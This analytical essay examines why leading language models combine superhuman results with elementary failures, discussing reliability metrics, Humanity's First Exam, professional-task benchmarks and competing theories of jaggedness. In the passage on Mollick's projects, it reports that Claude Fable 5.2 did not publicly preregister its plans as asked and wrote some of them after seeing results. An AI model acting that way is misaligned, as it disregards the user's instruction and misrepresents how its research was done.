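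If OpenAI did train Astra on such games, the result would show that practice can teach a model to explore and experiment in games of this type. That would still count against the view that a network with fixed weights cannot learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, but it would be weaker evidence for a general ability to learn. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it argued that models reason well only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and a verifier to train against. Astra's score contradicts this claim only if the games were truly new to it.

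The critics may also have been right that the models of March lacked something. The fast rise doesn't rule this out, because developers may have added what was missing. One thing Sol lacked was a memory of its own reasoning, which two settings restored. Critics who say that language models need a new architecture before they can learn from their actions now have a harder case to make, because they must specify which kind of learning they mean.

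Sutton means learning that lasts, which ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests. People who completed a game typically took about eight minutes. ARC Prize itself stresses that the rules never change, nothing happens by chance, and every game has a definite end. The next game does not require anything the player learned from the last one. A model that forgot each game as soon as it had won could still score 100 per cent, but it would be poorly suited to a job where the first year's mistakes are supposed to improve the second year's work.

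## What superhuman results beside elementary failures show

By November 2026, systems built on language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet leading models could still miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. Researchers call such abilities uneven or "jagged". Sceptics take these errors as a sign that something essential is missing, while optimists expect the next version to fix them. To judge between these views, we need to know how often such errors happen, whether they recur on the same questions, and what else might explain them.

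### Getting it right every time

Pass@k gives a model credit for one success in k attempts. Someone who hands over a task and doesn't check the result needs a different measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass^k is simply p^k. The usual estimate from n recorded attempts, c of them correct, which *CausalDS* (2026) applies to data analysis, is

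pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

or the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only successes. With five right answers in six attempts, pass@4 is 100 per cent, but pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33 per cent.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this stricter measure to questions that most people find easy. The Google team wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family differ in wording, objects or layout but share the same logic. In one family, the model must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family only if it gives 16 right answers, four to each prompt. It cannot search the web or run code.

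The top five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt but passed only 85.8 per cent of the families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt and passing 92.4 per cent of the families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 per cent, and the weakest model passed 18.6 per cent.

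Some drop is inevitable, because 16 answers offer more chances to fail than one. If each of Astra's answers had the same 2.2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, it would pass 0.978^16 of the families, or about 70 per cent. By the same sum, models with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy would pass between 52 and 72 per cent. All of the top five did better than that, so their wrong answers must be bunched together. The table shows how many families Astra would pass if its errors were bunched to different degrees:

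| Families that contain all the errors | Wrong answers within those families | Families passed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.2% | 70% |
| 20% | 11% | 83% |
| 8% | 27.5% | 92% |
| 2.2% | 100% | 98% |

Astra's result is closest to the third row. In this simplified picture, it is almost perfectly reliable on about 125 families and gets roughly a quarter of the answers wrong on the other 11. Its failures are concentrated in a few families rather than spread randomly across all of them, and even in those few it answers most questions correctly.

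The errors also affect several variants of the same question. Astra's error rate of 2.2 per cent is equivalent to answering about 12 of the 544 prompts wrongly every time. If each of those prompts belonged to a different family, Astra would fail 12 families, or 8.8 per cent. If it answered them wrongly only some of the time, the errors would have to be spread over more prompts, and even more families would fail. Astra failed only 7.6 per cent of families, so in some families it must have answered more than one variant wrongly. At least some of its errors therefore depend on the kind of question and not just the wording. Yet all of the top five scored 100 per cent when Kelly and colleagues required only occasional success instead of perfect consistency, so none of them failed any family completely.

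On longer tasks the gaps are often more definite. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet agent five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent succeeded every time on 12 tasks, sometimes on another 12, and never on the remaining 63, for an average success rate of 19.3 per cent. If every attempt had had that same chance of success, the agent would have succeeded all five times on about 0.03 per cent of the tasks, rather than 13.8 per cent. Repeated attempts could help with the 12 tasks it sometimes completed, provided that someone could recognise a success, but not with most of the 63 it never completed.

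Stronger models seem to do better mainly because they reliably solve problems that weaker models solve only sometimes. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared OpenAI's Luna model with the stronger Sol at finding the causes of software failures, with three attempts per case. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved on some attempts but not others fell from about a third to 7 or 8 per cent. This resembles what RLVR does to a base model, though Luna and Sol may differ in other ways too.

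### Questions chosen because a model failed them

To select their simple questions, Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate four times on each of five models between May and June 2026, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that each model gets wrong 5 per cent of the time would pass this filter 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^20), and one with an error rate of 1 per cent would pass 18 per cent of the time. The team also required failures to look absurd, a criterion they called "shock value". The scores therefore overstate how often models fail at ordinary simple questions.

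The filter doesn't explain away the failures, because the leading models of November weren't on the panel. The panel included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, so a question could qualify even if none of the stronger models got it wrong. Astra made its errors months after the team chose the questions, though it may share weaknesses with the earlier OpenAI model on the panel.

The same kind of selection happens with difficult questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer. When the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 per cent, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). Early scores on either exam are low partly because of how it was built.

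Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 per cent). Visual mistakes would be common even if models handled pictures and text equally well, because 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58 per cent, include a picture. Allowing for this, prompts with a picture produced, on average, at least about twice as many errors as prompts with text alone.

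Kelly and colleagues also found that longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. One plausible reason is that a model can check its arithmetic by writing out the steps, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning may start from the same misreading. RLVR has taught models to write at length before they answer, so it may have helped least with questions about pictures.

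### Professional work and "Jagged AGI"

Google DeepMind and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested professional-level visual work in Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA). Experts from 83 occupations helped prepare 200 tasks that would each take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. In one task, the model receives plans, cross-sections and exterior drawings of a five-storey building, and has to find doors and windows that don't match and prepare a presentation about them.

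*Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku*, a Polish article from Spider's Web, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 56.6 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54.3. Each figure is the average share of the harder requirements that the model met, weighted by importance, not the share of projects it completed. Specialists overlook things too, so whether 56.6 per cent is a poor result depends on how many of these requirements a specialist would meet in the same few hours.

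The researchers also took away Carbon's tool for viewing images but let it keep its programming tools. Carbon turned pictures into patterns of text characters and wrote scripts to analyse them. Its score fell by 5.9 points, so it kept almost nine-tenths of its score without looking at the pictures directly, though it had to process 85 per cent more text. The workaround was resourceful, but the experiment can't show how many of the missing 46 points better vision would recover.

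In his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, judged Fable 5.2 by giving it large projects. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with people. He considered Fable close to meeting this definition and called it "Jagged AGI". He thought its jaggedness was harder to describe because it no longer consisted of simple errors.

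One project was to turn a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into an enjoyable website. Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a childish game in which the visitor rang bells. Fable also gave confident readings of poems without accounting for what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them on its own.

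In another project, Fable wrote a research paper on how fees affect the number of new companies. Mollick thought it was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because Fable responded to every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to preregister its plans publicly, but it didn't, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

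These are the impressions of one experienced user with early access, but they need not conflict with the exam. When Fable had to answer 16 times, it gave at least one wrong answer in about a quarter of the families. Someone who tries each task once will seldom see a mistake that appears in one answer out of thirty. Mollick could be right that simple errors no longer spoil a typical session, while a company that runs the same step a million times a day would still see thousands of them.

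### Uneven rewards and uneven effort

The training method suggests that models excel where a verifier can reward them and remain ordinary elsewhere. If so, their weaknesses should lie mostly in work that no program can check. Mollick's website fits this explanation, because no program can tell whether a page about poetry is dull. So do the complaints Mowshowitz collected from users, who say Astra solves very hard problems but misjudges what people want.

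Humanity's First Exam fits this explanation less well, because a program could easily check most of its answers. A developer could, for example, generate millions of pictures containing a known number of mugs to train a model to count. Developers may have focused instead on skills that customers pay more for, such as mathematics and software. The failures would then reflect developers' choices about what to reward, which they can change, rather than a limit on what they can reward.

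Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn this idea into a formal theory. In their account, each weight update helps some abilities more than others, and a training run has a limited total amount of change to distribute. If G_i is how much ability i improves during training, they define the jaggedness of m abilities as

J = (1/m) Σ (G_i − mean)²

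Suppose four abilities improve by 40, 40, 5 and 5 points. The mean gain is 22.5, and J, the variance of the gains, is about 306. If all four had improved by 22.5 points, J would be zero. Shu and Wei prove, under certain assumptions, that concentrating the updates on a few abilities must produce uneven gains. They predict that a larger model trained on the same narrow objective will remain uneven, that adding an objective for a neglected ability will improve it, and that forcing a more even distribution will somewhat reduce performance on the strongest abilities.

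The theory is useful because experiments could show these predictions to be wrong, but so far it has only been worked out mathematically. J also depends on how a researcher groups the abilities. If each strong ability in the example shared a category with a weak one, both categories would improve by 22.5 points and the unevenness would disappear. The proofs also assume that updates never make any of the listed abilities worse, but RLVR has made some models unable to solve problems they could solve before.

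The economist Joshua Gans offers an account in which nobody has neglected anything. In Gans (2026), *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a model knows the right answers at points scattered at random along a line of tasks, and has to estimate the answers in between. It is accurate near a known point and unreliable in the middle of a long gap. Gans compares this to a bridge with pylons at uneven distances. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone who crosses the bridge spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

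0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Users likewise meet a model's gaps more often than their number would suggest. Twice as many pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still cover 80 per cent of the distance on the long ones. On this account, a larger model would make smaller errors everywhere but be just as uneven in relative terms. Average performance could improve for years while people kept finding surprising failures.

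Gans deliberately assumes that the right answers vary so irregularly that no general rule could predict them across a gap between known answers. Some knowledge is like this, such as which street in a town has the bakery. But someone who has learned long multiplication doesn't need examples close to every new pair of numbers. Gans's model therefore shows how a system that only fills in between known answers would behave, but it can't show that language models are such systems, which is much of what sceptics and optimists disagree about.

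### A skill with holes in it

A network may also learn a skill only as far as its training tasks require. A cashier who only has to decide whether a bill exceeds £10 can round most of the prices and still nearly always be right. She will make mistakes when the total is close to £10, and she won't be able to give exact change.

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) reproduced this pattern in a small network whose task he understood completely. In each round, the network sees a board of four entries, each of which adds a weight to one of five slots, and has to predict what kind of board will come next. Only the total in slot 1 matters. A total of 2 or more switches a hidden mode on, a total of 1 or less switches it off, and anything in between leaves it as it was. The mode determines how likely each kind of board is to come next, so the network also has to remember earlier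 rounds. Tsiokos trained it only to predict the next board, never on the totals.

He then used linear probes to see which totals he could read from the network's activity. For slot 1, the probes were right 97 to 98 per cent of the time, but for the other slots only 5 to 10 per cent. The network had kept the part of the addition required for judging boards, and the rest was of little use for that task. When it misjudged a board, the total in slot 1 was usually close to one of the limits.

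These errors barely showed in average performance. On ordinary games, the predictions differed from the true probabilities by less than 0.0003 bits. On some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, the network was off by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, an error as large as if it had mistaken one hidden mode for the other.

This account predicts that failures will cluster where the training tasks never required precision, and that practising the intermediate step directly will remove some of them. Tsiokos tested the second prediction. Training a network on the totals as well, and feeding its results into the prediction, reduced the number of boards it misread by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. But some errors remained even when he supplied exact totals, so a system can have the right intermediate result and still fail to use it reliably. The network misread at most 2 boards when each possible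 total had a separate input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as plain numbers.

The networks were tiny and learned by prediction, not RLVR, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. His result still suggests testing whether a larger model trained on thousands of chart problems has learned to read charts only as precisely as those problems required.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026), the writer Aatish Bhatia trained a small language model to solve the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model learned from a million solutions, all starting from randomly scrambled boards, and then solved 99.9 per cent of new random boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, it made several wrong moves and then tried to move a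 tile that couldn't move. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

Bhatia attributes the failure to the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards probably included none. Positions one move from the end still appeared in training a million times, because every solution passes through one. The model handled them perfectly after a long series of moves but failed when given the same positions at the start. It had therefore not learned a general rule for choosing a move from the current tiles, although its results on random boards suggested that it had.

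Adding some easy boards to the training set would probably fix this failure. It looks like evidence of a deep defect because an ordinary person who could solve the hardest boards would find this one trivial. RLVR could also fix it, but slowly. The model gives the right first move a probability of at most 3 per cent, so at most about 22 per cent of groups of eight attempts would include it even once. RLVR would also help only if somebody thought to include puzzles that looked too easy to be worth practising.

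### A general lack, or an unfair comparison

Some researchers think such failures occur because models lack one underlying ability, such as grasping the physical world or forming general rules. If so, a model taught to do one elementary task, such as counting mugs, should still fail at another that nobody has thought of, until it gains the missing ability.

There is some evidence of a common pattern across companies, which would support this view. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) describes six AI systems by 18 capabilities, including kinds of memory, control of attention, understanding of objects and space, and social understanding. The researchers used a language model to rate how much of each capability every test question demands, from 0 to 5, then used the systems' answers to work out the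 level at which each system began to fail. These levels varied more between capabilities than between model families.

The profiles share a shape, so the unevenness is not an accident of a single training run. But the companies train similar networks on similar text, buy similar practice tasks and compete on the same benchmarks. Such similar training would produce similar profiles even if the networks could learn all 18 capabilities equally well. A profile of a system trained on a very different mixture of tasks would be more informative than another profile of a standard system.

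The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam are similarly ambiguous. LeCun might attribute the misjudged positions and directions to learning too little from the world. But reading the third letter of each word in a neon sign doesn't require understanding how objects fall or break. A network that compresses a picture too coarsely before reasoning about it could make the same mistakes, and processing the picture in more detail might then be enough to correct them.

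Another possibility is that the profile looks strange only because people compare it with their own. People easily recognise a mug but find it almost impossible to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, while a pocket calculator multiplies them instantly but cannot recognise a mug. Prunty and colleagues based their scale partly on human ability, so most adults would meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority would meet a level 5 demand. Any system that learned differently from people would probably look uneven on such a scale.

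People also fail at elementary questions. According to Faisal, the four human raters who checked the questions in Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, lower than any of the top five models, even though Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly. If human errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right about 21 per cent of the time. Human errors surely cluster too, so the true figure would be higher. But we won't know whether people would beat Astra's 92.4 per cent until a group of them has answered every variant four times.

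Human errors also reflect persistent weak spots, not just lapses of attention. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers gave 70 people everyday reasoning questions. In one, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and the participant has to say where Chicago now is. When the researchers later repeated the questions each person had got wrong, the second answers were moderately consistent with the first, though this varied by category.

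The comparison makes the failures much less shocking, but it doesn't make them harmless. Employers know roughly which mistakes people make, and have organised work around them for centuries. Prunty and colleagues argue that predictable failures matter less than unpredictable ones, because a manager can avoid giving a system tasks it reliably fails. A weaker model with known limits may therefore be more useful than a stronger one that fails without warning. This is a good reason to care about unevenness even if it has no deep cause.

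### Whether failures vanish as a class

The same profile can support opposite conclusions because both sides can always find examples. Suppose a model answers 99.9 per cent of a million simple questions correctly. A critic could post a new embarrassing failure every day for almost three years from the thousand it gets wrong. If the next version answers 99.99 per cent correctly, an optimist can point to 900 corrected answers and a sceptic to the 100 remaining failures. Both would be right, but the best and worst examples don't show what kind of change took place.

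It would help to know whether failures disappear as a class or only one at a time. A developer can make a model answer a well-known question correctly by adding that question to its training data, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model can handle similar questions. Humanity's First Exam allows a modest test, because Google has published 112 of the prompts and keeps 432 private. If later models improve much more on the published prompts, their developers have probably fixed individual failures. If they improve equally on both sets, the fixes extend at least to similar questions. New kinds of question, written after the models have finished training, would be a harder test.

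One could also measure how much work it takes to find new failures. Google is running a public competition until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that current models get wrong. The organisers of such a contest could record how many questions people try for each failure they find, then repeat the contest with the next generation of models. If people found thirty failures per hour of searching this year, three the next and none the year after, whatever subjects they tried, the general-lack explanation would be hard to defend. If the old failures disappeared but people kept finding new ones just as quickly, the sceptics would have a much stronger case than they can make with a list of examples.

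A training experiment could separate the explanations more directly. A developer could use RLVR to train a model to count objects in generated pictures, then test it on real photographs and on tasks it had not practised, such as following a path through a maze. If missing rewards are the problem, counting should improve on photographs too, but path-following need not. If both tasks rely on a poorly learned step, such as locating objects precisely, both should improve. If the model lacks a more general ability, it should do well on pictures like those in training but fail on photographs of unusually arranged objects.

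Mollick's experience suggests watching whether the model or the user finds the mistakes. Fable could fix a dull website in minutes, but only after he objected. If a later model, given a kind of work it had never practised, noticed that the result was dull, that a paper had grown too long, or that its count of the mugs kept changing, it could repair failures that no developer had foreseen. That would be strong evidence against the view that people must patch such systems one fault at a time.
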